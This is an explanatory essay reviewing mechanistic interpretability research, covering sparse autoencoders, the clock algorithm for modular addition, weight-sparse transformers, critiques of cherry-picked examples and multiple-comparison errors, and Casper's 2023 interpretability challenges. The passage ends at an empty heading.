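If only a few features are active at any moment, a sparse autoencoder, which uses only a few at a time, might be able to undo the overlap and recover them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed this in late 2022 and tried it first on artificial data, where they could check the results against the true features. A team at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. OpenAI researchers scaled up the method that same year.

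The work went from a bottleneck with a handful of features to a commercial product in less than two years, and each step depended on the one before. This is the best evidence for the second premise. The method is also general, since a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to pick an easy behaviour first, so it may offer a way to avoid the streetlight effect. Segerie later said that sparse autoencoders were the main reason he had become more optimistic about interpretability, though he didn't change his view of the field's priorities.

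Still, a method can run on a large model without explaining it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* warns that circuits built from learned features hide complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the choice of features as well as the model's real mechanism. It also mentions earlier circuits of sparse autoencoder features that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which come from the same line of work, can be applied to commercial models, but with less rigour.

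### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, so on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where 113 counts as 0 and 114 as 1. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The aim was to understand grokking, which happens when a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly learns the general rule. This network quickly got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

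The algorithm they found inside the model is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, so each step is about 51.4 degrees. Adding 5 and 4 means turning five steps (257.1 degrees) and then four more (205.7 degrees), for a total of 462.9 degrees. A full turn leads back to the start, so wrapping around needs no separate operation. The remaining 102.9 degrees is two steps, so the answer is 2.

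The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle rather than the angle itself. It combines them using the standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is right. But the nearest wrong answers score 0.62, which isn't much of a gap, and with 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network gets around this by doing the same sum on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed. With 7 numbers, the scores on three circles look like this:

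| Steps from the right answer | Circle at normal speed | Double speed | Triple speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Only the right answer scores well on all three circles, though a wrong one can score well on one of them. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five of 56 possible speeds. Its score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the speeds k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

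The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for the Mary and John circuit. A formula with just those five waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the team replaced the real scores with the formula's, the network's error on new pairs went down. Removing the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others helped slightly.

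The explanation also solved the original puzzle of why the network improves suddenly after a long period in which it seems only to have memorised. The clock mechanism grows gradually during that period, and the sudden improvement comes later, as training clears away the memorised answers that were interfering with the mechanism.

Other researchers soon found that the result depended on details. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong's team also found that one network could run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same task. Algorithms can differ even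 between tiny networks that both add modulo a prime, so we can't assume that a tiny network and a huge one share them.

The method did extend to other toy problems, with some work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the clock from modular addition to other group operations (rules for combining things, such as shuffles of a list). Multiplication was harder. Earlier researchers had analysed networks that multiply modulo a prime with the same mathematical tool that worked for addition, found a mess of frequencies, and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the tool. The network uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the analysis uses a mathematical basis that matches this, the same clock appears clearly. The tool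 that worked on one easy case had therefore led researchers to misjudge a closely related one for a while.

### How language models add

Soon after finding the clock algorithm for modular addition, Nanda guessed that none of its Fourier machinery, which represents numbers as waves, would carry over to other problems. He described modular addition as a weird task.

He was too pessimistic. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study which found that language models including GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2 represent numbers with waves of several frequencies. MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, and attention layers use fast waves for remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Ordinary addition needs the size estimate because it doesn't wrap around, and a circle alone can't distinguish 14 from 114. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark then found that language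 models place numbers on a helix, which is a circle stretched out along a line, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a camp that rejects the idea of one tidy algorithm and attributes right answers to a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover some cases. Other researchers have found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. A tiny network adding modulo 113 need not have anything like these heuristics or circuits.

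In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the toy result. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, questions such as what month comes six months after August, which is modular addition in ordinary language. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle and that small transformers add by rotating around a circle. It was therefore natural to guess that Llama starts at August and rotates halfway around the circle to February.

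Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as if it were an ordinary arithmetic question, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Researchers tested this with activation patching, inserting the relevant activity from the August question into an unrelated addition prompt. If Llama had used the month circle, the patch should have produced some trace of February, or perhaps a 2. Instead, Llama tended to answer 14, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. Even when Llama got a question wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum of 30 in 63% of attempts. Llama could often add correctly but then fail to convert the sum to a month.

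Llama still uses waves like the toy model's, representing the sum with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suit a decimal system, rather than every 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, in clusters that each handle one circle. Most neurons in the toy model, a one-layer transformer, also specialised in a single frequency. When the researchers changed Llama's circles to encode a different sum, its answers about months, weekdays and hours shifted to match, but only when the activity was raised to about ten times its natural strength. They suggest that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

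After a patch, Llama also sometimes output 114 instead of 14. Both numbers sit at the same point on any circle that repeats every 2, 5 or 10, so telling them apart requires other information. The researchers suspect that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small.

The one-layer transformer offered a useful idea about how networks might represent numbers, but extrapolating from it gave a wrong prediction about how a large model would handle the most similar task. Anyone who assumed that Llama worked the same way would have been confidently mistaken. Using the small model to decide what to look for would have worked well, as long as researchers followed Nanda's advice to check.

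*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure is widespread in language models, but that in networks trained on addition from scratch, the way text is split into tokens determines whether it appears. It also reports that models can converge on a similar representation of numbers and still differ fundamentally in function. This complicates the case for universality, because researchers who find a familiar pattern in a large model could easily assume that the model also uses the familiar algorithm.

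This example also went further in model size than in difficulty. The networks grew from one layer to 8 billion parameters in three years. The behaviour went from adding two numbers to adding a number to a month. Casper's objection to toy tasks still applies, since a person could write a program to do either in a minute. (The actual mechanism did surprise the people who looked for it, which counts for something.)

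### Models trained to be easy

The most literal current version of this strategy is to make the model itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

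They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of parts that could still do it, holding every other part at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability.

People then spent about a day each interpreting the circuits for three simple-looking tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether they are single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

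Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the text so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. The researchers predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability that nobody had trained to be interpretable. Studying a small case taught researchers something new about other models, as defenders of starting with easy cases expect.

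Gao uses these results in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as evidence of progress since 2022. The heads in the Mary and John circuit have 64 channels each, or well over 1,500 in total. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is complicated, because Wang and colleagues had to explain a model that already existed, while his team built models for the purpose. He also says randomly selected neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

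The three interpreted circuits already get messier as the tasks get harder. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. The total is 100 for tracking a variable's type and at least 283 for the bracket task. The team thinks it could have understood the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit.

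*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a replication by Jacob Drori of Anthropic's fellowship programme, raised a more serious problem. Drori trained his own small sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that the circuits are smaller and look interpretable. But he could also prune a model to perform a nonsense task, which was to follow a sentence about a woman with "when" and a sentence about a man with "is". The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he". The original model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have built the circuit from unrelated parts of the model.

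Drori also pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the unpruned model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the opposite rule. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong. He concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method rather than in sparse training. His models were smaller and he replaced missing activity with zeros rather than averages, so the problem may be less severe in the original study. But Casper drew the same worry from Ramanujan and colleagues, and here it arises even in models designed to be easy to read.

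The OpenAI team says sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, which Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls "a terrible cost". The team hasn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed that as a challenge in late 2026. The original paper says it will be infeasible to interpret frontier models completely this way, or to train interpretable ones from scratch.

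The paper offers two ways around this. One is to build a series of sparse models up to roughly the ability of GPT-3 and look for motifs that also occur in ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned translations between them called bridges, and to restrict the sparse model to a narrow, important subject such as deception. In early tests, the researchers changed one feature in a sparse model and sent the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Both tasks came from the simple set, and the paper doesn't test the method on deception.

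When Gao announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on a forum in November 2025, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to larger circuits, such as the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. He said these presumably involve many more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, Gao's ladder of intermediate models will not reach those tasks, however many models it includes.

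### The small cases nobody counted

Induction heads, superposition and modular addition are famous because they led to further results. Anyone who traces a result in a large model back to a toy model will therefore find a toy model that was useful. Three successes out of 10 small cases would be an excellent record, but three out of 300 might be a poor use of researchers' time, and nobody appears to have counted the cases that led to nothing further. To encourage discouraged colleagues, Potts lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks before their recent success. His list has the same selection problem, because it leaves out the fields that stayed irrelevant.

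Nanda's list of suggested projects has about thirty entries on algorithmic tasks, from finding the larger of two numbers to five-digit multiplication, and it came with a sign-up spreadsheet. Someone could start by counting how many of these projects anyone finished, how many produced a clear mechanism, and how many of those mechanisms helped a later researcher understand a language model.

Even a full count would not show what researchers would have found without the toy models. A team studying numbers in GPT-J might have noticed the waves anyway, since checking a list of numbers for repeating patterns is standard. There is a stronger case that toy models contributed to sparse autoencoders, because the toy models gave researchers reason to expect the method to work before anyone had built it at scale.

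Nanda's failed prediction also makes the second premise harder to apply. He knew the clock mechanism as well as anyone and expected it not to appear outside the toy model. If he had discarded everything he thought wouldn't scale, he would have discarded the part that turned up in Llama. Researchers who keep everything avoid that mistake, but then they can't discard method A.

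## What published papers show about how cases were selected

Published papers contain some evidence about how researchers chose the cases they reported, although nobody has counted the small cases that produced no useful results. Much of this evidence supports the critics, but an experiment that Casper cites also weakens one part of his argument.

### Showcase images and typical ones

Casper's clearest example of cherry-picking is feature visualisation, a way of finding out what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make that part as active as possible. If the resulting image is full of dog faces, the part probably detects something about dogs. A well-known 2017 article on the method by Chris Olah and colleagues has a cover made of images that are easy to describe.

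Casper tells his readers to look instead at random images from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of visualisations. He reproduces some from a deep layer of the Inception-v4 network. They are noticeably harder to make sense of, and he says they are typical in his experience. His warning about selected images is fair, but the comparison isn't controlled. Olah and colleagues used a different network, Inception V1, and deeper layers tend to respond to more complicated things, so the network and the layer may explain some of the difference that Casper attributes to selection.

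Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had already measured how much such images help people. They showed each participant two photographs, one that strongly activated a particular feature map (a detector that the network applies across an image) and one that barely did, and asked them to pick the one that strongly activated it. In some trials participants could consult images synthesised with Olah's method, and in others real photographs that strongly activated the same feature map.

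Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. With no help, they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap in accuracy was wider, with 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

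Casper uses this result against one of Olah's examples, a neuron that seems to respond to cats, foxes and car hoods, though Casper thinks the car hoods look more like pool tables. Olah and colleagues checked their interpretation against photographs that activate the neuron, so Casper asks why anyone who has the photographs needs the synthetic images. One reader replied that a synthetic image can show which aspect of those photographs the neuron is sensitive to. Casper agreed that the two work well together, but he still wanted tests on a task rather than intuition.

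Borowski and colleagues also tested the charge of cherry-picking. They compared how well people did on feature maps hand-picked for being interpretable, most of them by Olah's team, and on randomly selected ones. People did only slightly worse on the random maps, and the difference was not statistically significant whether they were helped by synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). If the hand-picked maps had been badly misleading, the difference should have been much larger.

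With ten participants, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The task was also easy by design, because the photographs came from the two extremes of activation, and people who are right 92% of the time have little room to improve. Still, unlike Casper's comparison, the test measured the effect of hand-picking directly, and it found little effect.

Both findings could be right, because an image can be hard to describe and still be useful. Participants disagreed widely about whether the synthetic images made intuitive sense, and the researchers admit they were often surprised when someone identified the right photograph. Picking attractive examples may have made the method look more intuitive than it usually is, but not much more informative.

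### Four papers from one conference

Casper tried once to judge papers he hadn't picked individually. He searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability" and found four. He says he didn't try several search rules and keep the one that suited him. In his view, none of the four papers tied its method to anything of practical value. One described its results as "obviously better" than the alternatives.

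Four papers are too few to show much. If half of all interpretability papers met Casper's standard, four chosen at random would all fail about 6% of the time. If a quarter met it, all four would fail about 32% of the time. The fact that all four failed is therefore some evidence against a large majority of papers meeting the standard, but it can't distinguish a field where a quarter of papers meet it from one where none do.

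Casper was also the only judge, and he knew which answer would support his argument. His search covered interpretability in general. The "obviously better" paper, for example, was about feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Several of the circuit papers he criticises, including the one on Mary and John, came out after 2021, so his sample provides very little evidence about them.

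### The reasons researchers give

Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because an interpretable algorithm can solve it. They also wanted something harder than usual, and an ordinary English sentence in a real language model was an ambitious case by the standards of 2022. They say that most earlier researchers had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones in general terms.

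"Interpretability in the Wild" presents its explanation of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". The streetlight critique applies to this claim because other tasks may not have an interpretable solution.

Researchers who return to the task tend to give practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* calls it "a tractable benchmark", but also gives a reason unrelated to ease. GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, and a study of failures needs errors to examine.

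The choice of examples matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether standard methods merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. When a dataset mixed two tasks that a model handles through different mechanisms, the methods still returned one circuit. The paper warns that such a circuit can score well on faithfulness, and suggests grouping examples that seem to share a mechanism before searching for circuits. This would make the result depend less on how a researcher assembled the dataset, but the researcher would still choose the task.

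### How tasks get passed on

Tasks that researchers have already studied are natural tests for new methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods that locate circuits or features. They included indirect object identification and arithmetic because both had been studied extensively. But they warn that studying the same tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods may improve only on a few familiar kinds of input. They therefore added two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely studied.

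One of the two datasets contains 260 artificial multiple-choice questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", each with four lettered options. The prompt contains the answer, so the questions test whether a model can handle the format rather than what it knows. The other dataset, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains 7,500 school science questions that developers use to evaluate language models. Mueller and colleagues say theirs is the first causal investigation of how language models perform on it.

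The science questions are the more important addition, because no short program could answer them. They also provide a test of the method-selection claim. If the methods that do best on the Mary and John sentences also do best on the science questions, easy cases are a decent guide to harder ones.

The choice of model limits the choice of task too. There is little point in explaining how a model does something it can't do, so Mueller and colleagues measured the accuracy of each model first:

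| Model | Indirect object | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Science (easy) | Science (challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 small, one of the most studied models, can do only one of these tasks. Researchers who keep using it because tools and earlier results already exist have ruled out the other tasks before choosing a behaviour to study. Mueller and colleagues add that such a small model may use different mechanisms from larger ones. Llama, the largest of the four models, does worst on indirect objects, possibly because it predicts other sensible ways to continue the sentence. That would be another reason not to use the task to rank models from weak to strong.

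No one seems to have published a count of the tasks and models in circuit papers, so it's hard to say how much of the field works on cases like these. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability research, lists some circuits for replication, covering indirect objects, acronyms, comparing years, argument names in Python documentation, pronouns and balanced brackets. A person could write a short program for most of these, though pronouns are harder. The list is a set of test problems rather than a random sample of the literature, so although it shows which tasks are familiar, they may not be typical.

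Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, set out to record the architecture, technique, code availability and model size in the studies they reviewed, but not the task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, counted publications by keyword, not by task. One of their Web of Science searches, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", found only 23 publications from 2024. They explain that researchers publish much of this work on blogs and forums, which the databases leave out, and that many relevant papers don't use the label.

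Somebody would therefore have to collect the papers largely by hand. Even then, the count would leave out tasks that researchers tried and dropped, which are needed to check Casper's suspicion of p-hacking.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Selection also happens within a single study, when a researcher searches many components and reports the ones that look meaningful. Neuroscientists showed how this can mislead in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

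Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. Casper also complained that work on groups of neurons lacked a correction for multiple tests. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold for accepting a result by the number of tests. For a search through GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, it lowers a 5% threshold to 0.035%. If all the heads were irrelevant, about seven would pass the uncorrected threshold by luck, while the chance of any passing the corrected one would be about 5%.

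Correcting for multiple comparisons works only if the researcher counts every test. In a model with 144 attention heads, also trying pairs of heads adds 10,296 candidates, and readers can't correct for hypotheses that a paper leaves out.

A correction also doesn't help if the pattern is real but unrelated to what the model learned. Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. The probe did better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. Random weights change how words are represented without erasing the differences between them, so a probe can still use those differences.

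They suggest a control that runs the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The trained network's result counts only if it beats theirs:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

The experiment compared a trained BERT with 20 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random baseline. In a third test, on a different model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and those on the final layers clearly outperformed the random baseline.

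With only 20 copies, the test is fairly insensitive. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass the usual 5% threshold only by beating all 20. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. The trained model may well represent sentiment better than a random one in ways this experiment could not detect.

All three demonstrations use probes. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues rely on earlier work, including exhaustive studies of toy models that found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, as well as explanations for random networks. They consider beating a random network a very weak test, because they think the deeper problem is that the data often fit several explanations equally well. If a network has two routes to an answer and either one is enough, a circuit containing either route alone can pass a faithfulness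 test. The backup heads in the Mary and John circuit show that real models have spare routes.

None of these controls corrects for streetlight selection, since a team can pass them all on an easy task.

### Fifteen more prompts

Researchers can answer part of the objection by reporting what happens beyond their showcase. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. (OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers instead limit the connections.)

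They showcase the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat" with 98% probability. When they switch off all MLP neurons except a circuit of 11, the model keeps 95% of that probability. Switching off only those 11 reduces the probability to a fifth of the original, whereas switching off 11 random neurons barely changes it.

The team then ran the same procedure on 15 more prompts, and 14 of them reached the 95% threshold within a limit of 50 neurons. The exception was "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny", where the model predicts "paper". Another prompt barely passed, with 49 neurons. An appendix gives the results for each prompt, including these two.

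The circuits did less well on the other test, which measures how far the word's probability falls when a circuit is removed. At the size where they first reach the 95% bar, only 8 of the 14 successful circuits match the showcase by cutting the probability to a fifth or less. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model keeps 90% of its original probability without them, so it must have other ways of predicting the word. Larger circuits do better, and with 20 neurons each, 11 of all 16 pass the removal test.

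Korznikov and colleagues describe the extra prompts as "in the style of TinyStories", the collection they trained on. The model gives the target word a probability of at least 80% in every one. They don't report drawing the prompts at random, or say how many they considered. They did sample neurons at random, both the 100 they scored automatically and the 20 they examined by hand.

The 80% minimum restricts the test to endings that are easy to predict. The model's average error on unseen stories corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 23% for the next token, a figure that a few very surprising words can lower a lot. The 14 successes make it unlikely that the hungry Jack prompt was a fluke among prompts of its kind, but they don't show how often the method works on the stories as a whole. Since the circuit search is automatic, the team could have drawn prompts at random from unseen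 stories, with no minimum probability, and reported how many passed both tests.

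## Tests on problems the researchers did not choose

A more direct way to check for streetlight selection is to have someone else set the problem, so that the researchers can't pick an easy case. The person who sets it knows the answer, which is hidden from the researchers, and can therefore tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds good.

In February 2023 Casper released two small trained networks and challenged anyone to work out the rules he had used to label their training data and explain how each network worked inside. Casper recounts in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, working as a team, solved both challenges, one of them "with some reservations". The prize was a $1,500 donation to charity from Casper and Nanda.

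### A classifier with a hidden template

One of the networks was an image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Casper had sorted the images into two classes by adding up the pixel differences between each image and one particular handwritten 1, regardless of which digit the image showed. Images with a very small or very large total went into class 1, and the rest went into class 0.

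In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe how they worked this out. They started with the layer of 200 neurons just before the output and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to plot each image as a point on a two-dimensional chart. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then made a feature visualisation for each neuron and noticed two common kinds, which looked like a 1 and the negative of a 1. Feature visualisation was one of the two most useful tools here, although Casper had criticised researchers for showing off their best examples of it.

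Casper had published the hidden 1 as a hint. When they plotted it on the chart, it lay further out along one arm than any other image. The most extreme image on the other arm was an ordinary 0, which did not help them, but the negative of the hint matched that arm perfectly.

Their final rule scores each image by summing x(c − ½) over all pixels, where x is the pixel's brightness in the image and c is its brightness in the hidden 1, both between 0 and 1. Images with an intermediate score go into class 0. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

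It doesn't look much like Casper's rule, but the two are almost the same. Suppose every pixel of the hidden image is either fully black (0) or fully white (1). Then the difference between two pixels is

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

You can check this by putting in c = 0, which gives x, and c = 1, which gives 1 − x. Summed over the image, the distance equals a constant minus twice the score. So "very near or very far" from the hidden 1 means "like the 1 or like its negative". The relation is approximate for real MNIST images because they have some grey pixels.

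Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 of the network's neurons (the detectors) detect the 1, 31 (the anti-detectors) detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. If either group is active enough, the network answers class 1. They first tested this by setting neurons to zero, but the anti-detectors' resting activity is below zero, so this pushed almost every image into class 1. When they instead set neurons to their lowest recorded activity, the results fitted their explanation. Switching off the anti-detectors reduced performance to chance on images resembling the negative and barely affected images resembling the 1. Switching off the detectors did the reverse.

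Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. The researcher first restates the explanation as claims about which inputs are interchangeable for each part of the network. They then replace each part's activity with its activity on a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent, and do this for all the parts at once. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change.

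Suppose the network is given an image that closely resembles the hidden 1. According to the explanation, a detector's activity depends only on the score, so it can be replaced with that detector's activity on another image with nearly the same score. The anti-detectors should be inactive, so their activity can come from any image that shouldn't activate them. The activity of the 121 idle neurons can come from any image. The network then classifies a mixture of activity from unrelated digits. When the scores of the matched images were within about 1% of each other, it still gave its original answer 93–94% of the time, so roughly 6% of its behaviour doesn't fit the explanation.

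This is a harder test than the faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues used for the Mary and John circuit. It checks the claims about what each part responds to, and it counts individual answers instead of comparing averages. But the score depends on how much activity the explanation allows to be swapped. Someone who claimed that every detail of every image mattered to every neuron could not swap any activity, and would score 100% without explaining anything. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's score is impressive because they allowed so many swaps.

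Casper later regretted giving the hint, which had let one person find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. This is plausible because their visualisations had already suggested a 1 before they plotted the hint, but their final rule uses the exact image he gave them.

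### A network that never learned the rule

The other network was a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and answers 0 or 1. Casper's rule for this one is deliberately ugly. It keeps a running total, starting from zero:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, add the remainder, and subtract 5.
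4. Add 5.5 if y is less than 133 − x and the total is below −3.

The label is 0 if the total ends up negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 9, the first two steps give 3 − 2 = 1. In the third step, 4^1.5 is 8 and leaves no remainder, so the total drops to −4. That is low enough for the fourth step to raise it to 1.5, so the label is 1.

The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several standard circuit tools on it, including looking at attention patterns, patching the attention outputs and ablating MLP neurons, before they found the structure elsewhere. Attention contributed very little, since the network still gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time when they froze each attention head at its average pattern.

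With attention frozen, each input number contributes a fixed list of values, and the network adds the two lists. Only two directions in the result matter much. In effect, the network looks up one value for x and one for y, adds them, and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. It does the same with a second pair of lookup tables, and the MLP layer combines the two checks so that the network answers 1 only if both sums pass. The four tables have 114 entries each, or 456 numbers in total, and reproduce 91.5% of the full network's answers on 12,769 pairs.

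Causal scrubbing preserved about 94% of the labels, but it tested only the later half of the explanation, from the two sums to the answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested the earlier half separately by checking that pairs with the same sum lined up where they predicted.

They did not find Casper's rule, and they argued that nobody could recover it from the network because the network had never learned it. The network had mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and interpolated the rest, guessing answers from nearby examples. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", but he would have liked to know why the network made mistakes near curved boundaries between the two labels when it had done so well on the irregular stripes produced by the third step.

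Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't see the missing rule as a loss for mechanistic interpretability. They wanted to know what the model was doing, and they found out most of it. They don't expect the original rule would help them predict the model any better. Casper agreed that it wasn't a loss in general, but he thinks it counts against some of the reasons for optimism. In his view, streetlighting has encouraged the idea that networks run neat programs, like the clock that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular addition network. If networks mostly interpolate, there will usually be no such program to find. He adds that this makes "microscope AI", the hope of learning new facts about the world from a trained network's internals, less promising.

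This argument relies heavily on one network. The researcher wrote a rule that no sensible person would guess and trained a tiny model on half the examples, so it is not very surprising that the model memorised. The result shows that a network can label almost everything correctly without containing the rule behind the labels. It does not show how often this happens in large language models.

Defenders see the challenges as a success. Two "somewhat experienced" researchers basically solved two problems they hadn't chosen, spending about 24 working hours on each. Heimersheim spent a few more days on the extra tests and write-up. Casper had expected the problems to remain unsolved for longer. This result would have been unlikely if circuit research worked only on hand-picked tasks.

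But it is hard to turn this into a success rate. Several other people who attempted the challenges told Casper they were stuck, and nobody knows how many others gave up without telling him. Casper also describes both problems as "completely toy", and says future ones shouldn't be.

### Looking for trojans in photographs

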